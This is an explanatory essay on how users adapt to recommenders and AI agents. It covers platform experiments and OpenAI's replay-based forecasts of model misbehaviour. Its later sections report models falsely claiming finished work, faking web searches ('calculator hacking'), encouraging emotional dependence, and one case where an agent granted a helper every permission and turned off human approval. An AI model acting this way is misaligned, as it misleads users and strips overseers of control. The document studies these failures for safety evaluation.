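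When a retrained recommender makes people more alike, its feedback loop may not be the cause. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) measured the effect of feedback by comparing two recommenders that used the same method. One learned from people's ratings of the items it had recommended. The other also made normal recommendations but learned from ratings of items picked at random, so its own choices could not affect its training data.

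In a simulated world based on MovieLens ratings, feedback made users' recommendations more alike. But in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulated world, the recommender that learned from random items homogenised users more than the one with feedback did. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the assumptions built into a recommendation method, and the amount of data it has, can matter more than feedback.

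Chaney and colleagues compared what people chose with an ideal, while Krauth and colleagues compared what two systems recommended, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. People in the original simulation may well have become too alike, but retraining on the system's own results may not have been the reason. A drift experiment needs a similar comparison, such as the one with the memoryless email agent in the first section.

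Krauth and colleagues also offer a correction for the bias in a recommender's records. It gives more weight to ratings of items that the system was unlikely to show. In the simplest form, a rating of an item that had a 10 per cent chance of appearing counts five times as much as a rating of one that had a 50 per cent chance. Their version improved the accuracy of predictions in both simulated worlds. But its guarantee holds only if people respond to an item in the same way whenever they see it, so the method can correct for which items were shown but not for changes in the people rating them.

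### What carries over to agents

The difference between a drifting record and a drifting person applies to agents with memory. If an assistant stops asking about settings files, it gets no more answers about them, so its notes on the subject go out of date or rest on a few old remarks. This can happen even if the user never changes.

The weighting correction would be much harder to apply to agents. A recommender picks items from a list with known probabilities and shows the same items to many people. An agent writes its replies, and any particular reply of several hundred words has a tiny probability, so dividing by that probability would let a handful of odd replies dominate the data. Agents also have no shared list of items that a researcher could use to measure how much two users overlap.

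An agent's actions have consequences that these simulations leave out. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening at most, and the viewer knows what she watched. In the invented example, the programmer's assistant edited a shared settings file, and the change remained without her noticing. The recommender models don't represent checking, because their users see every item they respond to. A model of an agent's user needs a separate variable for how much of the agent's work she checks, and a rule for how the agent's behaviour changes that amount.

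Boredom can also have opposite effects in the two settings, damping a recommender's feedback loop but amplifying an agent's. A viewer who is tired of crime dramas stops clicking on them. The recommender treats this as rejection and shows her something else, and her interest recovers. A programmer who is tired of permission requests may keep approving them because that is the quickest way to make them go away, and the agent treats those approvals as consent.

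## What long experiments on real platforms found

The recommender simulations disagreed because they used different assumptions about how people respond. Companies with millions of users can observe the response directly by giving a random group a different version of a product and comparing that group with everyone else. If people adapt slowly, the difference between the groups keeps changing after a typical test ends, and the company may choose the wrong version.

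### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X, formerly Twitter, has offered its users two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders and hides some of those posts and adds others from accounts they don't follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). X was not involved in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

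About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment measured the effects of both starting to use the algorithm and giving it up.

| Share of participants who | Kept chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Kept algorithmic feed | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
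| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Viewed Ukraine's President Zelensky negatively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on produced a statistically significant difference in every row, and switching it off produced none. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This was smaller than the sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people preferred to take personal problems. The estimate for switching the algorithm off was 0.02, also in a conservative direction, and was precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 in the opposite direction.

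Seven weeks with a different feed had no significant effect in either direction on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The asymmetry probably arose because people changed whom they followed. The algorithmic feed showed posts from political activists 27 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often. Some people who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, so they would have kept seeing those activists' posts in their chronological feeds after switching it off. When Gauthier and colleagues compared the two groups' chronological feeds, posts from conservative accounts took up 9 percentage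 points more of the feed among people who had switched (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points).

The two groups of users may also have differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was the default, so those on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it and may react differently to what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

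A similar test of an agent could mislead a developer, because restoring the old version does not undo the changes users made under the new one. Suppose she suspects that a new version has made users careless, so she gives some of them the old version back. Users who wrote broad permission rules while the new version was behaving well would still have those rules, just as X's users still followed the same accounts. If these users behave no differently, she might wrongly conclude that the new version had no effect.

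### Two weeks against two months

The experiment on X shows that users' choices can preserve an effect, but it doesn't show how often later adaptation overturns an early result. The broadest evidence on that comes from companies that run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two or more versions of a product. Large platforms run at least 10,000 of these tests a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on after a day comparing their experience.

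Most of them did not consider it common for an effect to reverse, so that a change that helps at first later does harm, or one that harms at first later helps. The paper cites Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft, who could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

The paper also cites Netflix, where launch decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with those based on two months of data 95 per cent of the time. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 test versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used each version's first 14 days to predict its average effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured average. They counted a version as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically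 significant.

The 95 per cent figure overstates how well the two-week rule worked, because most versions were not worth launching at either date. The rule found 65 per cent of the versions that the two-month rule would have launched, and 79 per cent of the launches it recommended were correct. Together, the three figures imply that about 96 of every 1,000 versions were worth launching at two months, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90 per cent of the time. The two-week rule would have found 62 of the 96, missed 34 and launched 17 versions that the two-month rule would have rejected.

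Two other results are stronger evidence for short tests. The two-week rule never chose a version that was significantly harmful at two months, and its predictions were neither too high nor too low on average. Many of the disagreements may therefore come from statistical noise instead of adaptation. But the two measurements overlap, because the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day period, and neither measurement can detect a response that takes a year.

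The size of an effect changes over time more often than its sign does. When Pinterest added badges to its app, daily users rose by 7 per cent at first, but the long-run gain was 2.5 per cent. Other effects grow. The workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the response follows the gradual adjustment formula in "The mathematics of a model that changes its own data", tests of one week, two weeks and three months would all get the direction right, but they would measure 15, 28 and 88 per cent of the final effect, respectively.

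### Where short tests misled

Sigerson and colleagues list three kinds of change whose effects are more likely to reverse: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The pricing cases involve a bias related to how far ahead customers book, which can occur without anyone changing their habits. The quality cases are closer to what an agent's users might experience. The effect at Pandora, a music service also in the table, more than tripled but kept its sign.

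| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
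| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | Sessions per user rose for three days | Sessions per user fell, significantly so after almost two weeks |
| Pandora played 1% more advertisements | Listening fell by about 0.02% | Listening fell by about 0.07% |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the YouTube case and Facebook's experiment with low-quality content. In both, the lower-quality version attracted more use at first and less later. Facebook's notifications probably worked similarly. A notification can bring people back to the app that day, but frequent notifications may wear them out. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) attributes the eventual recovery to people using Facebook more unprompted once it sent them fewer notifications, and notes that this shift took a long time.

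The Bing experiment has the most detail on how people adapted. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) gave half of 2.2 million users an older, worse ranking algorithm for 47 days. At first, these users searched more because they had to rephrase failed queries, so a company that counted searches as a sign of satisfaction would have preferred the worse algorithm.

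A different measure would also have avoided that mistake. Song and colleagues measured how often a search led to a page on which the user stayed for more than 30 seconds. This success rate fell as soon as the results got worse, so a one-day test would have given the right answer. A test based on sessions took almost two weeks to show a significant fall.

The researchers then followed about 5,000 people who first encountered seriously degraded results in the third week or later, and compared them with similar users of the normal search engine. For about a week, the affected users wrote longer queries and made more of them. After that they came back less often, with up to 20 per cent fewer sessions a day than the comparison group. They also switched to easier searches, such as typing the name of a website they already knew, and the share of these searches peaked at 40 per cent above the comparison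 group's. Their click rate dropped at first but recovered to about the normal level, even though the algorithm had not improved.

The same thing could easily happen with an agent. If the programmer from the first section stops giving her assistant difficult work, its success rate will rise, and its memory will fill with easy tasks that went well. A simulation with a static user would keep including the difficult tasks and correctly show that the assistant still fails at them. But it would leave out the fact that her real use no longer produces evidence of those failures, or corrections the assistant might have learned from.

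### A year of extra advertisements

Pandora's experiment comes closest to the timescale that concerns researchers who study drift. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different levels of advertising for 21 months. The group with the most advertising heard 84 per cent more advertisements per hour than the group with the least.

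On Pandora, one extra advertisement an hour reduced listening in the final month of the experiment by 2.1 per cent. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so an experiment lasting a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. A short test would still have shown that listeners dislike advertisements, but Pandora needed to know how many listening hours it would lose for each one it added.

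People mostly responded by coming back less. About 40 per cent of the decline in listening came from listeners who were no longer active in the final month, 42 per cent from active listeners who used Pandora on fewer days, and only 18 per cent from shorter listening on the days they used it. A simulation in which listeners return as often as before could therefore reproduce less than a fifth of the decline, however realistic their behaviour within each session.

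Users also changed some habits faster than others. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, in which more than seven million users heard different numbers of advertisements for 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

Usage records could not have replaced the first experiment. When Goli and colleagues applied standard statistical methods to ordinary variation in advertising, the results suggested that more advertisements reduced paid subscriptions, whereas the randomised comparison showed that more advertisements increased subscriptions.

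### Automated viewers and recorded histories

The platforms' own experiments can't easily separate what an algorithm does from what its users want. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two with programs that watch YouTube. The researchers selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a panel of Americans. The selection included far more heavy viewers of far-right content than a random sample would.

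For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: always play the top recommendation in the sidebar, pick a random video from the sidebar, or pick a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

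preference = partisanship of the real history − partisanship of the rule-following account

On average, the accounts that only followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations were pulling people towards the extremes. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

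They also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond when a viewer's tastes change. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was longer, the homepage took longer to adjust, while the sidebar took about the same time. One part of a system can therefore keep an outdated record of a user while another part is up to date, which could also happen in an agent with several kinds of memory.

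This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's algorithm, as it was in early 2023, would lead a passive viewer steadily towards extreme videos, but much weaker evidence about whether recommendations had changed the real viewers. The accounts that followed fixed rules had no tastes to change. The real histories came from people who might have been using YouTube for years, and the calculation counts anything they had learned to like in that time as preference.

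Suppose a viewer would have had a partisanship score of 0.10 without any recommendations, and that two years of recommendations raised it to 0.20. An account that copies her recent history and then follows the recommendations scores 0.15. By this method, the recommender would appear to moderate her viewing by 0.05, even though it had already doubled her score. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the design could not have detected it.

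The experiment on X makes the possibility more plausible, since choices its users made under the algorithm continued to shape what they saw. The two findings are compatible, because a recommender could influence people's tastes over months and still recommend milder videos than they would by then choose for themselves. The automated accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues don't think this affected YouTube's recommendations much, but they can't rule it out.

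### How far this applies to agents

These results are strong evidence against the claim that short tests usually mislead. People who run thousands of experiments rarely see an effect reverse, and most of the known exceptions fall into a few recognisable groups. A developer who only needs to know which of two designs people will use more can often rely on a test of a few weeks with real users. She should be more careful if one design is more flattering, more intrusive or less accurate, because short tests of similar changes misled Facebook, YouTube and Bing.

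It is still uncertain how rare reversals are. The workshop participants thought published accounts exaggerate the problem because a surprising reversal makes a better story than a result that held up. But other kinds of selection could hide reversals. Companies usually end tests with very large effects early, especially when the change is obviously bad, so nobody learns whether those effects would have lasted. They reserve their longest tests for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, which makes the experts' agreement more informative than any count of published cases.

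The bigger difficulty is that none of the experiments above measured whether people check a system's work less carefully, or whether their changed behaviour altered what the system tends to do. Most platform experiments track how much people use a product, so they would not detect that someone who uses a coding agent as much as before has stopped reading its changes. A few track opinions, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes seldom shift opinions enough for a typical experiment to detect.

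A test that gets only the direction of an effect right is also less useful when the agent learns from its users. For a single launch decision, it may not matter much if a good change turns out to be three times as good as the test suggested. But if a one-month test puts g, the strength of users' reaction in the first section's model, at 0.1 and g later triples, as the effect did at Pandora, total drift rises from 1.11 to 1.43 times what a static user would show. If g starts at 0.3 and triples, total drift rises from 1.43 to 10 times that amount, so the test would miss most of the drift even though it got the sign right.

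## What replaying real conversations reveals about missing adaptation

Platform experiments measure how people's use of a product changes, but not how often an AI system misbehaves as a result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI have come closest to measuring that, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed real ChatGPT conversations with newer models to forecast how often those models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. This let them estimate how much error came from using conversations people had with an older model.

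### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If someone asked GPT-5.2 to add up some expenses and then to check the total, GPT-5.4 would receive both requests and GPT-5.2's sum, and would answer the second request. The replay ends with that reply, so nobody has to invent the user's reaction. In replayed coding sessions, a simulator invents it.

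An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track. Another model then grades every reply against fixed instructions for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real GPT-5.4 conversations.

Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine mostly concern misleading conduct, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation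 with an attached file, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release and revised them afterwards using an improved simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour whose actual rate is 10 in every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. When a behaviour's actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time.

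Replay had a harder time beating the simplest forecast, which is that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average by the score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful when the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it beat that forecast in eight of 11 categories.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues forecast that it would fall to 1.7, but they later measured 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the earlier rate.

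### Separating the environment from the conversations

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is its rate in the simulation when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations. This is the forecast.
- B is its rate in the simulation when it continues its own conversations, collected after release.
- C is its real rate after release.

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

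C/A = (C/B) × (B/A)

C/B compares the same model in real use and in the simulation, with conversations from the same release, so any difference comes from the artificial environment, for example because a search tool returns different results. B/A keeps the model and the environment the same and changes only the conversations. If A is 10, B is 12 and C is 24, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4, with a factor of 2 from the environment and 1.2 from the conversations. If C were 10, the two errors would cancel out and the forecast would match real use.

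B/A is close to the part of performative risk that a static test misses, if we treat GPT-5.2's conversations as the current data and GPT-5.4's as the data after people have responded. But adaptation is only part of what B/A measures, because it also includes everything else that changed between the two periods, such as the news, the school calendar and who was using ChatGPT. GPT-5.4's own conversations also contain its earlier replies, which may affect its next reply whatever the user does.

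The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the conversations can explain at most that much of the calculator-hacking miss, leaving a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

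By July 2026, the environment had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2 times for harmful content, with most errors small enough to be chance. But the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

### The case that adaptation matters little

These results are the best direct evidence that leaving out adaptation does little harm. If people had changed their requests in ways that strongly affected GPT-5.4's behaviour, conversations from GPT-5.2's users would have been a poor substitute for those from GPT-5.4's users. Yet the worst error from using them was a factor of 2.5, while the environment caused much larger errors. A developer with limited time would have done better to fix the software than to model how users change. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead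 of one brought no meaningful improvement. These results fit the evidence from Bing Copilot that people tend to keep making requests in the same way.

Replaying much older conversations also worked surprisingly well. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a test that used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Calculator hacking, a behaviour new with GPT-5.1, appeared at a similar rate in the WildChat replays and in real use, so users did not have to adapt to the model to bring it out.

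Some errors were much larger than the averages suggest, as the range that covers 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts extends to a factor of about 11. Errors were also about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as in the others. Sheahan and Carroll note that forecasts got worse where people's use of AI has moved furthest from WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and few resembled a long task with tools. These results show that old conversations are a poor guide to new kinds of work, but not that people changed because of how AI systems treated them. Most WildChat users couldn't have asked for such work, because the models they used couldn't do it.

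### How much adaptation the comparison could detect

An error of 2.5 times is small compared with 21, but not compared with the changes OpenAI wants to forecast. Only six of the 20 categories changed by that much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so in the other 14 the error would be larger than the real difference between the models. An error of 2.5 times was the worst case, though, and most categories will have had smaller errors.

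The short measurement period is a bigger limitation. The GPT-5.4 conversations come from 12 to 26 March 2026, between one and three weeks after release. If people close 10 per cent of the remaining gap each week, as in the earlier example of gradual adjustment, their behaviour during that fortnight would reflect, on average, about a fifth of their eventual change. The comparison is therefore good evidence about habits that change within days, but weak evidence about habits that change more slowly.

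The people in GPT-5.2's conversations had also adapted to similar models already. If several years of using ChatGPT had taught people to paste in whole contracts and accept the summary, conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would both reflect that habit, and B/A would be close to 1 however much the habit affected the model's behaviour. Comparing neighbouring releases shows only the further adaptation to the newer one, and these releases came one to three months apart. The WildChat result partly answers this objection, because its users had much less experience with chatbots and the forecasts were still fairly good for ordinary conversation.

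GPT-5.2 encouraged emotional dependence in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. People who grow attached to a chatbot may well write to it differently, which could lead it to encourage dependence more often. Changes in the conversations could account for a factor of up to 2.5 in this threefold miss, or for none of it. Even if they account for most of it, they could reflect a different mix of users rather than users adapting to the model.

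The grader also looks only at the model's reply, so if GPT-5.4 falsely claims to have finished a task, that counts once whether or not the user catches it. If users stopped checking the model's work altogether but kept writing similar messages, the measured rate would not change. With a coding agent, users no longer checking is the change most likely to turn a misleading reply into real damage.

The method also doesn't cover drift through memory or training. The researchers sampled individual conversations and did not follow anyone from one to the next, so they couldn't see an agent's notes on a person build up or change its behaviour. They also studied each model as released, without tracing how users' reactions might have shaped a later version. If g, the strength of the user's reaction in the first section's model, works mainly through memory, a small B/A is weak evidence about g.

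The experiments with several turns don't fill these gaps. Extending a conversation means inventing the user's replies, and a simulator that is too polite could introduce as much error as it removes. Even a perfect simulator would add minutes of interaction, not months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using simulated users who respond to what the model writes, but for a different purpose. They test conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where some problems may emerge only in long exchanges. These tests use deliberately difficult cases, whereas the replays estimate average rates. One extra reply may be enough to estimate an average, even if it misses how a vulnerable person's conversation gets worse over an hour.

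Williams and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what models can do. OpenAI likewise calls it a major concern that any release will change what people send, especially if they adapt to new abilities. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were both chatbots that people used in much the same way. Once an assistant can work unattended for a day, its users may give it jobs that don't appear in any of the recorded conversations.

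### Changes within a single release

Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehaviour week by week while the same model was in use. For the median category, the rate varied more within a release than between neighbouring releases. For the categories with the most variation, switching to a new model made the bigger difference. They left GPT-5.4 out of this analysis because they had too few weeks of data.

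OpenAI changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and made other adjustments during these periods, so this may not be due to users alone. For example, a new line telling the model not to use its browser for sums could cut the rate of calculator hacking for everybody overnight, even if the weights and the users did not change.

Chance will also have affected the rarer rates. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.1 cover four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. At the model's measured rate of 5.5 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000, the grader would flag two or three a week on average, so it would not be unusual to see one flag in one week and five in the next.

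Comparing A with B avoids the problem of changing instructions because both rates come from the same simulated environment. Researchers could avoid it in weekly data too by replaying each week's conversations through the same copy of the model with the same system prompt. Any variation beyond chance would then come from the conversations, although it could still reflect new users or a change in the news rather than adaptation. Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasts might improve if they used only the most recent conversations instead of several months' worth.

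### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay because a single reply can involve hundreds of actions, such as running commands and editing files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the result of each action. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of similar actions and read-only versions of network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had them. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart.

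OpenAI later used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Both models continued from the same point in each task. The grader flagged 73 of Sol's replies and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

Both models receive the same history, so this is a fair comparison of what they do next. Using it as a forecast assumes that people would have reached the same point with either model. Employees who found that Astra overstepped less often might check its work less and give it riskier jobs, and the damage they failed to catch would then fall by less than half. OpenAI cautions that the results do not directly measure safety among outside users, whose work differs from its employees'.

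In one flagged case, an employee asked for an automated helper that would check for failing code tests every hour and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission, turned off the requirement that a person approve each action, and scheduled it to run. The replay ended with that reply. In real use, the helper would have kept acting every hour without asking anyone, and how long that lasted would have depended on whether the employee was still in the habit of checking on it.

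## Experiments that can measure the effect of user adaptation

Replaying conversations can show what a new agent would do next, but not how months of using it would change people. To measure that change, a researcher has to compare people who have used the agent for months with similar people who haven't, while both groups are using the same version. Google developed a way to do this for search ads more than ten years ago.

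### Comparing new and experienced users on the same day

Google wanted to know whether certain ads lead people to ignore ads in general. An ordinary A/B test can't easily show this, because people who see more ads click on more of them just by having more to click on. This direct effect is often much larger than any change in habits, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found it practically impossible to correct for this variation statistically, so they changed the experiment.

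Their first solution was a post-period. After one group has spent months with version A and another with version B, both groups get version A. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from their different histories. A post-period can also show changes that outlast the version that caused them, such as which accounts people on X kept following. But it gives no results until the main test is over.

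The second solution gives results during the test. Every day, Google shows version B to a new random group from a large pool of people who normally get version A, and compares this group with people who have had version B all along. The researchers call this a cookie-day experiment because Google identifies users by their browser cookies.

Suppose people with version A make 10.0 clicks per 100 searches, people who get version B for one day make 12.0, and people who have had version B for three months make 11.4. Version B directly adds 2.0 clicks, and experience with it takes away 0.6. Experimenters call this second effect user learning, which means a lasting change in how a person responds to a product because of experience with it. An ordinary A/B test would show only the net gain of 1.4.

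When Google applied the method to ten changes in its advertising, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level each time, at about the same speed. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) attribute the shift in willingness to the relevance of the earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. They could predict how people would respond to many changes in the ads, but responses to changes in the page's design were much harder to predict.

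If the agent has memory, then after three months the user has new habits and the agent has new notes about her, so a difference between experienced and one-day users could come from either. To help separate the two, the experiment can include another group that uses the new version for three months with an agent that reads only the notes it had at the start. The table shows how this might look for a coding agent, using invented numbers.

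| Group | Harmful changes left in the project per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 4 |
| New version for one day | 6 |
| New version for three months, notes frozen at the start | 9 |
| New version for three months, notes updated as usual | 13 |

The new version directly adds 2 harmful changes, the users' new habits add 3, and the updated notes add 4. These effects aren't fully separate, because out-of-date notes make an agent more annoying to use, which may affect people's habits, and some of the updated notes are harmful only because they record habits that have changed.

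### Getting more from an ordinary test

Google's designs need extra groups of users, so companies tend to save them for a few important changes. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a method Microsoft uses on ordinary A/B tests. It compares how much each group has changed since the first period:

user learning = (B now − B at first) − (A now − A at first)

If clicks with version A rise from 10.0 to 10.5 because it is December, and clicks with version B fall from 12.0 to 11.9, the estimate is −0.1 − 0.5, or −0.6. Subtracting the change in group A removes the effect of December, as long as December affects both versions equally. If it doesn't, the estimate of learning will include part of the seasonal effect. In a test of an agent, a model update halfway through could cause the same error if it helped one version more than the other.

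In one of Microsoft's tests, a button on the msn.com home page that used to open Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, which looked like a success, but the increase shrank day by day. The method detected the decline, and Microsoft stopped the test early. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people had been clicking repeatedly because the button no longer did what they expected. If so, the extra clicks were a sign that people were struggling, as with Bing's degraded search results.

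The speed of learning is harder to measure than its size. Sadeghi and colleagues added an artificial effect to real data, with a true size of 1 and speed of 0.33 a day, and tried to recover both from a 14-day test. They compared their method with a design based on Google's, which spread the same users over 14 groups. Both estimated the size well. Their method estimated the speed at 0.34, with a standard error of 0.05, while the design based on Google's estimated it at 0.58, with a standard error of 2.1, which is too imprecise to be useful.

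*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) gets more precise estimates by using everyone who joins during a test. People who start on Monday have four days' experience by Friday, and those who start on Tuesday have it by Saturday. Comparing each group with people who start that day gives a separate estimate of the effect of four days' experience. The method averages these estimates, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. For example, estimates of −0.6 and −0.9 with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2 combine to −0.66, with a standard error of 0.09.

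In simulations based on the click records of 41,768 people, this made the confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method and about a third as wide as those from Microsoft's. It improved forecasts of the final effect much less, with an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.15 for Google's method and 0.16 for Microsoft's. More precise measurements of the first two weeks evidently don't remove much of the uncertainty about what comes later.

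The method also accounts for people who leave. In one simulated case, extra advertisements drove users away. Clicks per active user still rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the forecast long-run effect on that measure was close to zero. When Simionato and colleagues multiplied clicks per user by the share of users who remained and summed the results over future periods, the effect was clearly negative (−0.70). They had built both the early gain and the departures into the data, so the result shows that the method can detect such a pattern but not how common it is.

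*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes a way to forecast a new test's long-run effect from its early results and a large collection of completed tests. This method may eventually be useful for agents, but few developers will have enough completed tests yet. Most of the platforms that Sigerson and colleagues consulted lack a large enough set of long experiments, even after years of testing. The experts also expected early results to predict long-run effects less well for new products and radical changes, and many agents fit that description.

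### Learning the response from records

Experiments on real users can compare only versions that a developer is willing to release. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict how a recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. Earlier recommender simulations used handwritten rules for how preferences change, but they train a neural network to learn the rules from records.

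Each record lists what a recommender showed someone and what she chose. The network reads her history up to some point and outputs a belief about her current preferences u, in the form of a probability for each possibility. A separate formula, the choice model, gives the chance that someone with preferences u would pick a particular item. Together they predict her next choice:

P(next choice) = Σᵤ P(choice | u, items shown) × P(u | history)

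Training adjusts the network until these predictions match what people actually chose. Nobody has to tell it what anyone's preferences were.

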